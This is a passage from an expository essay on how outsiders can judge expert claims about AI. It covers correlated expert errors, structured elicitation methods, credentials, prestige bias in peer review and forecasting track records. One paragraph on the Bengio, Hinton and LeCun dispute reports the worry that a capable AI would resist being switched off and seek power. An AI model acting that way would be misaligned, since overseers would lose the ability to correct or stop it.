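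Kahneman and Klein (2009) reached a similar conclusion in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, although Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement and Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often right. They agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment with regular patterns, so that the available clues indicate what will happen, and enough opportunity to learn those patterns. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that experience has to bring immediate and accurate feedback.

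An experienced nurse on a ward for newborn babies can meet both conditions. Babies with an infection show early signs, and the nurse learns within days which babies were ill. A stock trader gets plenty of feedback but doesn't meet the first condition, because the market price already reflects most public information.

Members of a profession can be skilled at one task and have no skill at another, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. In *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997) found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate, and that accuracy differed much more between tasks than between forecasters. This suggests that a reader with limited time should consider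 the task being judged before comparing experts.

Judgements about AI also vary in how well they meet the two conditions. A programmer who uses a model every day soon learns whether its code runs, but those lessons can be misleading when a new model comes out. Astra, for example, far outperformed its predecessor at attacking Chrome's V8 engine. A mathematician who checks a counterexample works with fixed rules and can usually find a mistake by repeating the calculation.

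Company staff who decide whether a model could replace a rare weapons expert get almost no feedback, because nobody should run the decisive experiment. If a company restricts a model because it seems dangerous, the restriction may also prevent the attacks that would have shown the company was right. Kahneman and Klein describe the opposite problem in an early-twentieth-century physician whose actions made his own predictions come true. He often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid, checked by feeling their tongues, and spread the disease with his unwashed hands.

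Long-range forecasting is also hard to learn from experience. A researcher who makes ten-year forecasts can see how only three or four of those periods turn out in a career, and the technology may have changed completely by the end of each. The same researcher could have excellent intuition about why a training run is failing, because that problem comes up every week, but none about when AI will do most scientific research.

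Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, so their conditions matter less when an expert can run a test or a calculation, and most for threshold judgements and forecasts that depend on an expert's overall impression. They were too pessimistic about political forecasting when they read Tetlock's results as evidence that the long-term task was "simply impossible". Wintle and colleagues report that in a later US government tournament, forecasters from the top 2% of the first year worked in teams and beat the other teams by a wide margin for two more years. Most of the questions had answers within about a year, so participants were scored regularly, unlike Tetlock's earlier experts.

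### What do extra names add?

The average of several estimates is usually more accurate than a typical single estimate, because some people guess too high and others too low. The benefit depends on whether their errors are independent. Experts who went to the same universities, read the same papers and rely on the same benchmarks tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that n experts estimate the same number, that each expert's error has variance σ² (a measure of its typical size), and that the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

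σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

An average of m fully independent experts would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent experts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.1, this is 100 / 10.9, or about 9. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.

| Experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
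|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

When the correlation (ρ) is 0.3, going from 10 experts to 100 adds the equivalent of about half an independent expert, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds almost nothing. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that the effective number of independent experts can never exceed 1/ρ if the correlation is positive. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already called such ceilings "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

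Correlations of this size occur in practice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that when nine AI models judged the same 1,000 items, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found an average correlation of 0.39 between human experts in 40 panels of about 17 members each. Cooke correlated where the truth fell within each expert's stated probabilities, so the formula applies only roughly, but it would make a typical panel equivalent to a little over two independent experts.

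Wintle and colleagues describe a study in which groups of 5 to 9 people considerably outperformed the median individual. When the researchers combined all 58 participants into one group, it did only about as well as the average small group. Wintle and colleagues recommend panels of 5 to 12.

Adding a less accurate expert to a panel can improve its estimate more than adding another leading one. If two equally good experts have errors that correlate at 0.8, averaging their estimates reduces the error variance by only 10%. Averaging one of them with an outsider whose errors are independent but typically 30% larger reduces it by about a third. For a forecast about AI and jobs, a labour economist might therefore improve a panel of machine learning researchers more than another machine learning researcher would.

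Averaging does not reduce a bias that every expert shares. Suppose that 100 experts all rely on the same misleading benchmark, so each expects a milestone two years too late. Each also has an independent random error of about four years. The typical total error of one expert is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 years. Averaging all 100 reduces the random part to 0.4 years, but the two-year bias remains, so the total is still just over two years, and adding more experts would not bring it below two. Someone who estimated the error of the average only from the spread of answers might conclude that the panel was right to within a few months.

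Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a similar example of twelve evaluators trained so similarly that their biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their scores reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, but it cuts random noise to 29% of one evaluator's. The combined score would be much more consistent than a single evaluator's and almost as biased.

The formula applies only to averaging judgments. A large group can also divide up the work, with one member checking the statistics and another the biology, and a single reader who notices a mistake can improve a whole document, as Yarrow Bouchard did with the LEAP forecasts. The formula also needs a value for ρ, which nobody can calculate for a list of signatories who have never answered the same test questions.

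### Does agreement show that a panel is right?

Cooke tested this with the same 40 panels, in which 698 experts had made 10,189 forecasts of quantities whose true values were known or later became known. One measure of performance was statistical accuracy, or how well the experts' stated probabilities matched where the true values fell. Another was the size of a panel's errors relative to the true values. Panels whose members tended to err in the same direction had lower statistical accuracy but smaller relative errors. Both relationships were weak, and Cooke concluded that agreement does not predict a panel's performance.

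Cooke then looked at whether the experts who agreed most with their own panel were its most accurate members. The average correlation was close to zero (−0.08), but the experts closest to the consensus tended to be more accurate than their colleagues in panels that were accurate overall, and less accurate in panels that were not. Agreement with the panel is therefore a useful sign of an expert's accuracy mainly for people who already have some reason to think that the panel is accurate.

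The study is limited here because it measured agreement against the true answers. Cooke counted two experts as agreeing if both guessed too high or both too low, or if both their ranges contained the true value or both missed it. An outsider reading a joint statement instead sees that people endorsed similar words before anyone knew the answer.

How a group reaches agreement also matters. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups had to choose the best job candidate from information scattered among their members. Before discussion, 11% of participants favoured the right candidate. After discussion, 22% chose correctly in groups that had first done a warm-up task encouraging consensus, compared with 67% in groups whose warm-up had encouraged criticism. This was one small decision in a laboratory, but it is a reason to ask whether a panel's procedure rewarded people for disagreeing.

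### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers have developed several formal ways to collect expert estimates while limiting the influence of status. The Delphi method dates from the 1940s, when its inventors wanted better forecasts of technology. In its traditional form, it works as follows:

1. A facilitator sends the same questions to a group of experts, who do not know who the other members are.
2. Each expert answers alone and writes down reasons.
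3. The facilitator circulates the answers and reasons without names.
4. The experts revise their answers in private, usually over two or three rounds.
5. The facilitator reports the average or median of the final answers.

Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a famous one, and for the famous one to change position without embarrassment. The advisers to the International AI Safety Report, by contrast, all started from the same draft instead of making separate estimates.

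The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds conversation, and Burgman's workshops used a similar procedure. Experts investigate a question and give a first private estimate. They then see everyone's estimates without names, and a facilitator leads a discussion of what the question means, what evidence each person used and why the answers differ. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, with no need to reach consensus, and the facilitator usually takes a simple average.

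In IDEA, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, since people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. They then state how confident they are in the range. According to Wintle and colleagues, when researchers instead ask for a range that is 90% certain to contain the answer, the ranges typically contain it half the time or less.

Discussion can make people's errors more alike. It still helped in all six of Burgman's workshops, probably in part because it cleared up misunderstandings about the questions. But Wintle and colleagues cite a study of 211 teams in which discussion improved accuracy only if the more accurate members had also been the more confident ones beforehand. Otherwise, confident people could pull the group in the wrong direction. The private first estimate at least records what each person thought before hearing the others.

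### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. A typical panel has about 11 experts and 14 test questions from their field. The organisers already know the answers or soon will.

For each question, an expert states three values. The truth should have a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Suppose that two experts answer ten questions:

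| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of true answers | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Expert A's 90% ranges contained the truth eight times out of ten, and Expert B's only four times. Harkema (2022), in *Is every expert equal?*, sets out the formula that turns these counts into a calibration score. The first step is to measure the gap between the observed shares (sᵢ) and the expected shares (pᵢ):

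I = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

For Expert A, the two outer intervals contribute 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.1386 and the two inner ones contribute 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.0942, for a total of 0.0444. For Expert B, the outer intervals contribute 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) = 1.0751 and the inner ones contribute 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = −0.3244, for a total of 0.7507.

The second step multiplies I by twice the number of questions, giving 0.888 for Expert A and 15.01 for Expert B. The calibration score is the probability that a value drawn from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard statistical curve, is at least that large. It is 0.83 for Expert A and 0.0018 for Expert B. Roughly, a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as A by chance 83% of the time, and at least as badly as B about once in 550 tests.

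An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the score is Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the whole plausible range that each interval covers. If the plausible range is 0 to 100, an expert who gives the values 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

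An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their average information score. Suppose Expert A averages 0.23 for information and Expert B averages 1.15. B's ranges are much more precise, but A still gets about 99% of the weight because A's calibration score is far higher. The organisers then use these weights to combine the experts' full probability distributions for the question they want answered.

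### Is it better to weight experts by performance?

Wintle and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Abigail Colson and Cooke in which performance weights beat equal weights in 74% of 73 applications. Cooke also reports that, across 49 studies, the median of the experts' combined distribution was wrong by an average of 3.8 times the true value with equal weights and 2.2 times with performance weights.

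In those 49 studies, how Cooke combined the experts' answers made a much bigger difference than how he weighted the experts. When he simply averaged their best guesses, the average error was 1,472 times the true value. One wildly high guess can ruin an average, and some of the quantities varied over many orders of magnitude. In a combined distribution, an extreme expert among ten equally weighted ones contributes only a tenth of the probability, so the median moves much less. Simple averages looked so good in Burgman's workshops partly because the measure of error there limited the effect of extreme answers. For quantities such as the financial damage from an AI-enabled cyberattack, asking each expert for a range and combining the ranges into one distribution may be more important than deciding which experts to trust most.

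Comparisons between weighting methods can be unfair if the same questions are used to set the weights and test the result. An out-of-sample test avoids this by setting the weights on some questions and scoring the combined forecast on the others. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies, using 80% of the questions in each to set the weights. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 on a measure that combined statistical accuracy with information. Equal weights did better on statistical accuracy alone, but performance weights made up for this by producing much narrower ranges. Performance weights may therefore suit someone who wants a precise estimate, though anyone mainly worried about overconfidence has a reason to keep the weights equal.

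Harkema tested whether the differences between experts were more than luck. For each of 50 studies, he created 1,000 imaginary panels by shuffling the answers to each question among the experts. If all the experts had equal skill, the best real expert should do no better than the best imaginary one. Across all 50 studies, luck could not fully explain the differences. When he tested the health studies and the policy studies separately, luck remained a possible explanation for each group, though real differences are also harder to detect with fewer studies. His results suggested that the weights may work mainly by reducing the influence of the worst experts.

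The calibration formula supports that interpretation. A perfectly calibrated expert is about as likely to score 0.3 as 0.9, so much of the difference in weight between two good experts is chance. The formula can also give odd results with only ten questions. For example, an expert whose 90% ranges contained all ten true answers, five in each inner interval, would score only 0.55, less than Expert A, who missed two. Expert B's score of 0.0018 is much harder to explain by bad luck.

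Much of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke, who invented the method, and his colleagues. Cooke also co-supervised Harkema's thesis. Wintle and colleagues, who are more independent of him, describe equal weighting as robust and note that simple ways of combining forecasts usually work well. Equal weighting also takes less work, since nobody has to write a test.

In AI, it is hard to find test questions close enough to the one the panel has to answer. A panel estimating how much a model would help a novice in a virology laboratory could first predict the results of similar trials that are finished but unpublished. Experts may be more willing to take such tests than their reputations suggest. Of the 124 people who attended Burgman's workshops, only one refused to let the researchers use their estimates. Researchers have also used structured elicitation to study catastrophic risks from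 AI, but there are no past catastrophes of the same kind to test the experts on.

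## What can an outsider infer from credentials?

Few people who speak publicly about AI have taken the kind of test that Cooke gives his panels, so outsiders mostly have to rely on credentials. The economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of hiring shows when a credential is informative.

In Spence's simplest example, some job applicants will produce 1 unit of value and others 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. Applicants can buy education, which in this model does not make them more productive. An amount y of education costs the less productive applicants y but the more productive ones only y/2, perhaps because they find studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

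The credential therefore raises anyone's pay by 1. Getting it costs a less productive applicant y*, which isn't worthwhile if y* is more than 1. It costs a more productive applicant y*/2, which is worthwhile if y* is less than 2. If employers set the requirement y* between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants get the education, and employers can rely on the credential even though the education taught nobody anything. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from the credential.

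Real credentials don't perfectly separate good judges of a topic from everyone else. Suppose one in five people who comment on a topic judge it well. If 60% of the good judges and 10% of the others hold a credential, a person who holds it has a 60% chance of being a good judge. If 50% of the others hold it, the chance falls to about 23%.

A credential is evidence of a quality to the extent that it is harder to get for people who lack that quality. An Olympic medal is extremely hard to win, but about equally hard for good and bad judges of AI.

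### What do credentials in AI cost?

The Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, takes decades of work, and someone without a gift for research has almost no chance of winning it. It is excellent evidence that a person has done important research. But the committee doesn't check whether candidates forecast well or know any virology, and it often rewards work that is many years old. A poor forecaster can win almost as easily as a good one. (Among experts in other fields, as the previous section showed, status predicted accuracy only slightly.)

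A high citation count takes years to build, but it is easier to get for people who are already well known. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) considers citations a good guide to esteem but a crude measure of agreement, since researchers cite papers for many reasons. A paper that introduces a popular dataset collects citations from everyone who uses the data, whatever they think of the author's other opinions.

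Research jobs at leading AI laboratories usually require passing demanding technical interviews, so holding one is good evidence of technical skill. It may also bring access to unreleased models. But people who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to apply, so the staff's shared optimism about progress may partly predate what they saw at work. Many employees also own shares whose value depends on what the public believes about the company's models.

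Signing an open letter takes seconds, whether or not the signatory knows anything about the subject. A signature is more informative when the signatory has something to lose. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. People are unlikely to give up a job to issue a warning they don't believe, so his departure was good evidence that he was sincere. It wasn't evidence that he was right, because he could have left for the same reason and been mistaken about the dangers.

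AI company employees probably risked less by signing their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", because some of their bosses signed it too and employees could sign anonymously.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Credentials are only part of what an outsider can use. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other, and listed five kinds of evidence:

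1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. assessments by people who are able to judge experts, including degrees and other credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Novices usually cannot check an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks they can learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every point and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. He warns that quick, smooth answers are an unreliable sign of expertise, because skilled debaters can produce them without knowing much.

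Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts. Universities and professional bodies certify people who have mastered the methods and accept the basic facts that established experts consider fundamental. If a whole field is mistaken about something, it will certify people who share the mistake.

An expert's interests are often the easiest evidence for a novice to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that everyone in a field shares is much harder to spot. For example, researchers competing with other fields for money may all exaggerate the strength of their results.

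Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore confirm, without learning any astronomy, that an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right. This gives the novice some reason to trust the people that astronomer trained or recommends.

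### When do more names add evidence?

Goldman used probability theory to work out when a second expert's agreement should make a novice more confident. Suppose that experts X and Y both believe a claim. The novice should multiply the odds that the claim is true by two ratios:

[P(X believes it | true) / P(X believes it | false)] × [P(Y believes it | X does, and true) / P(Y believes it | X does, and false)]

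Suppose the novice starts out thinking the claim is 50% likely to be true, and X is three times as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false. Learning that X believes it raises the probability to 75%. If Y simply copies X, Y's agreement leaves the probability at 75%. The same happens if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. But if Y would agree with X 80% of the time when X is right and only 40% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement is twice as likely if the claim is true, and the probability rises to about 86%.

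Someone without separate data can still add evidence for another person's claim by listening to the reasons for it, looking hard for flaws and finding none, because they might have caught a mistake. When a famous researcher endorses a company's finding, an outsider should therefore ask whether the researcher could have discovered that it was wrong.

A smaller group can deserve more trust than a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. Goldman argues, for example, that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that novices could treat experts as independent until they had a reason not to. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field often learn from the same few colleagues.

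### Can novices apply these tests?

Levy accepts that Goldman's five kinds of evidence distinguish good experts from bad ones, but doubts that novices can use them when they most need to. Judging whether scientists rely on each other too much, for instance, takes detailed knowledge of their field. A biologist who has never studied the evidence for evolution in depth is right to trust colleagues who have. Critics of climate science call similar trust "groupthink", and a novice has no simple way to tell whether the critics are right.

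Credentials often fail for a different reason: both sides of a lasting dispute usually have them. Levy's examples include Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who sided with industry-backed sceptics. Track records can also be hard to judge. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Track records that are easy to judge tend to end disputes, so the disputes that continue are mostly ones that track records can't settle. Levy concludes that people mainly use these tests to extend their existing trust to new sources.

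This is a serious problem for anyone trying to decide who is right in a long argument about whether AI will be dangerous. It is less serious for claims about what AI can do, because many of them are visibly proved right or wrong within months. A novice can also respond to conflicting experts by becoming less sure, which takes less knowledge than deciding between them.

### Experts who judge outside their field

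Linus Pauling won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, and accused the medical researchers who found otherwise of fraud and carelessness. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) uses Pauling as an example of experts who judge questions in a field where they lack either the evidence or the skill to interpret it.

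Less obvious cases may be more common. Ballantyne notes that many questions need evidence or skills from several fields. The extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, so almost everyone who studies it is partly an outsider. The question of whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon also spans several fields, including machine learning, laboratory biology and the study of how attackers behave. Ballantyne thinks experts should be much less confident about such questions, though he sees nothing wrong with investigating them.

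DiPaolo (2022) argues that the explanation of what is wrong with trespassing should depend on the trespasser being an expert. As Levy summarises his view, experts can use their status to give their opinions unearned weight, a danger novices do not pose. In Spence's terms, the audience treats a credential that was hard to get in one field as evidence of competence in another.

According to *Friend or Foe?* (2024), some major scientific discoveries would have been impossible without trespassers. Levy and Varley accept in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders often have relevant skills and evidence, but add that outsiders need to know whom to defer to and how far. A physicist who writes about AI and jobs might be excellent at mathematics and still not know which findings labour economists consider settled.

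Outsiders may be able to recognise some trespassing. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that judges and jurors often can, by examining a witness's credentials and track record. Levy is more doubtful, arguing that a person needs expertise to know where one field ends and which skills carry over to the next. In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. There are no agreed boundaries for expertise on the dangers of AI. Most biosecurity specialists are trespassers if the relevant field is machine learning, but so are most machine learning researchers if it is the study of catastrophic risk.

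### Bengio and Hinton against LeCun

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Since 2023, Bengio and Hinton have warned that advanced AI could escape human control and even cause human extinction. LeCun has dismissed such fears as absurd. An outsider can find at least some evidence of each of the five kinds in this case.

Bengio and Hinton disagree with LeCun mainly over control. They worry that a capable system with almost any goal would have reasons to resist being switched off and to seek more power, and that competition will push companies to build such systems before anyone knows how to control them. LeCun argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, that engineers will design the goals of future systems, and that today's language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. In June 2023, Bengio and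 LeCun argued on opposite sides of a public debate in Toronto. About two thirds of the audience began on Bengio's side, and only a few per cent moved towards LeCun's. Neither side showed the clear superiority in argument that Goldman describes.

Counting supporters does not help much, because each side has many distinguished ones. The agreement between Bengio and Hinton is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be. They have worked closely for years and became publicly alarmed within months of each other, after seeing the same rapid progress in language models. Bengio's agreement still adds something if he would have noticed a flaw in Hinton's reasoning. But LeCun believes he has found such a flaw, and he was about as well placed as Bengio to notice one, since he once worked in Hinton's laboratory and wrote a well-known review of the field with both men.

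An outsider cannot use credentials to choose between them, because the same committee gave all three the same prize for related work. Hinton has since won a Nobel Prize in Physics, but that was also for his early research on neural networks.

Their interests differ more. LeCun was a senior scientist at Meta until late 2025, and strict rules on releasing AI models would have hurt the company. He then left to start a company based on his own alternative to language models. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI and would struggle to raise money if donors agreed with LeCun. Hinton gave up his job at Google, so he had the least obvious financial reason to warn about AI. This slightly favours the worried side, though people can become attached to a warning that has made them famous.

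LeCun and Hinton have both made predictions about AI that turned out badly, though neither prediction was about danger. LeCun underestimated AI in January 2022, when he said that no language model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, models were answering such questions correctly. In 2016, Hinton expected too much of AI when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later, radiologists were still in demand.

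An outsider can make more progress by splitting the dispute into parts. The achievements of language models since 2023, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, count against LeCun's low expectations of them. They are much weaker evidence about whether engineers will be able to control the goals of more capable systems. On that question, the three men's credentials mainly show that people who understand how neural networks work can reach either answer.

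### The same paper under different names

A famous name can also affect how carefully other experts check a claim. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which a finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a single paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same university. Nobody had posted or presented the paper before, so reviewers could not find out who wrote it by searching for it.

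The main comparison used 313 reviews from people who had accepted an invitation that named no author. Each reviewer then received a manuscript with Smith's name on it, Inoua's name or neither.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Vernon Smith | 23% | 19% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the paper's conclusions, although the data and conclusions were identical. The experiment involved one paper in one field and an extreme contrast in fame, so the effect of a typical professor's name is probably smaller. But the result suggests that when several experts approve a famous colleague's work, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the name has made each of them less likely to object.

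### Borderline papers at ICLR

Some evidence on prestige in machine learning comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences, which publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. Reviewers score each paper without being told who wrote it, and a senior researcher called an area chair makes the decision. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined 31,711 submissions from 2019 to 2025, focusing on 10,416 borderline papers, whose average scores were close to the level at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance.

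Ibrahim and colleagues counted a paper as prestigious if at least one author worked at a top-25 computer science institution. They divided the data into two parts and compared borderline papers with equal scores. The acceptance rate for papers without such an author was 0.5 percentage points lower in one part and 1.6 points lower in the other. The reviewers' scores showed no reliable gap, so the difference arose when the area chairs made their decisions.

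The gap was 3.4 points for papers that the authors had already posted online as preprints, where an area chair could have seen their names, and 0.2 points for the rest. This fits the idea that knowing who the authors were influenced area chairs, but does not prove it. Authors choose whether to post a preprint, and nobody knows which area chairs had seen one.

The evidence for the overall gap is also weaker than it first appeared. When Ibrahim and colleagues randomly shuffled the prestige labels among papers from the same year, they often got gaps as large as the real ones. They then applied the same method to 5,486 borderline papers from ICLR 2026, which they had not looked at when they planned the analysis. The gap there was 2.8 points, and only about 3% of random shuffles produced one as large.

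### Why 27 tests did not settle whether the gap was bias

Area chairs also read the papers and may notice strengths that the scores miss, so a gap at equal scores isn't necessarily bias. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore looked at what happened to the papers afterwards. If authors from less prestigious institutions had faced a higher bar, their accepted papers should have been unusually good, and their rejected papers should have done better than other rejected papers because some would have deserved acceptance.

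The researchers compared authors by prestige, country and gender. They used four measures of later success for accepted papers, including citations and novelty. For rejected papers, they added a fifth, the standing of the venue that eventually published them. This made 27 tests across the three comparisons. They would conclude that a group had faced a higher bar only if it had both a lower acceptance rate at equal scores and better results later.

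No group met both conditions. Some individual tests found differences, but the reliable ones for prestige were in the opposite direction, with papers from less prestigious institutions later receiving fewer citations. Ten of the 27 tests, including the citation tests for gender, gave no usable estimate of uncertainty.

These results do not show that the area chairs were fair, because prestigious authors may collect more citations for equally good work, which could hide a higher bar for everyone else. The method can provide evidence of unfair treatment when both conditions hold, but it cannot establish fairness if either fails.

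Comparing the later success of barely accepted papers would also fail to detect area chairs who used prestige as an accurate cue. Suppose that papers from top institutions have an average quality of 6.5 out of 10 and other papers 5.5, and that scores are so unreliable that the best estimate of a paper's quality is halfway between its score and its group's average. If one paper from each group scores 6, the best estimates of their quality are 6.25 and 5.75. An area chair who accepts every paper with an estimate above 6 would accept the first and reject the second, despite holding both to the same standard. Barely accepted papers would be equally good in both groups, so their later success would not show that the area chair had used prestige.

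Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone uses an author's university as a cue to a paper's quality. This is unfair to researchers at obscure universities who write good papers, and as Ibrahim and colleagues note, double-blind review exists to prevent it even when the cue is accurate. They did not show that the cue was accurate at ICLR, or that any area chair used it.

The example also shows when an outsider should rely on prestige. If scores were reliable enough to justify giving them 90% of the weight, the two estimates would be 6.05 and 5.95, and the authors' institutions would hardly matter. A credential is most useful to someone who cannot check a claim, and it should lose most of its influence once someone competent has checked the claim.

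At a 2023 conference on theoretical computer science, authors' names seemed to matter little once reviewers had formed an opinion. Reviewers learned the names only after submitting their first review, and could then change it. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) found that reviewers changed the overall score in 32 of 451 reviews (7.1%), and that these changes had no significant link to the rank of the authors' institutions. Reviewers knew that someone would analyse their changes, which may have made them more careful.

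### Language models as reviewers

AI systems can respond to prestige too. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ten published scientific papers and asked it to act as an editor and as a reviewer. They credited the papers to invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or two much less famous universities in the same states, and collected 402,500 responses between December 2024 and February 2025.

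The less famous universities lowered the model's quality scores by about 1% when it acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. They also raised its rate of recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely significant difference. That increase is much smaller than the effect of Vernon Smith's name on human reviewers, but the two studies are hard to compare because Howell and colleagues used papers that a leading journal had already published, so few were near the point of rejection. The results may also not hold for newer models.

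Howell and colleagues call the effect bias because they assigned the universities at random, so the affiliations carried no information about the papers. They did not tell the model this, however, and outside the experiment an affiliation might be informative. A second exercise gives a better reason to distrust the model's use of prestige. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1-nano, another small OpenAI model, to write CVs for the same invented authors, it gave tenure far more often to those at Harvard and Stanford, although tenure is actually more common at American universities that do less research.

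## Who has forecast AI progress most accurately?

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise, and several groups now have one on AI. Since 2022, AI specialists have usually predicted the pace of improvement better than superforecasters, and the heads of AI companies have sometimes done better than both. But almost everyone expected slower progress than occurred, and few individuals were more accurate than a simple trend line. Company leaders have also been much worse at predicting how quickly people would adopt the technology.

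### The 2022 Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts about threats to humanity and about many smaller, nearer events. So far, 38 of the 172 questions have known answers, and those 38 cover AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the four AI results. Three are benchmark scores, and the fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

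| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Over many questions, forecasters who were not biased towards slow or fast progress would give an average probability of about 50% to results at least as good as the actual ones. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters much more so.

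The experts gave Olympiad gold a probability of 8.6%, nearly four times the superforecasters' 2.3%. Since the event happened, the experts' Brier score is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters' is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. The two scores look close because a Brier score cannot exceed 1.

The experts' advantage disappeared when all 38 questions were combined. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. The climate questions may be part of the reason. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts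 0.60 million. Experts may simply have been more optimistic about technology, since they expected faster progress than superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat forecasts made by assuming either that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. These simple methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

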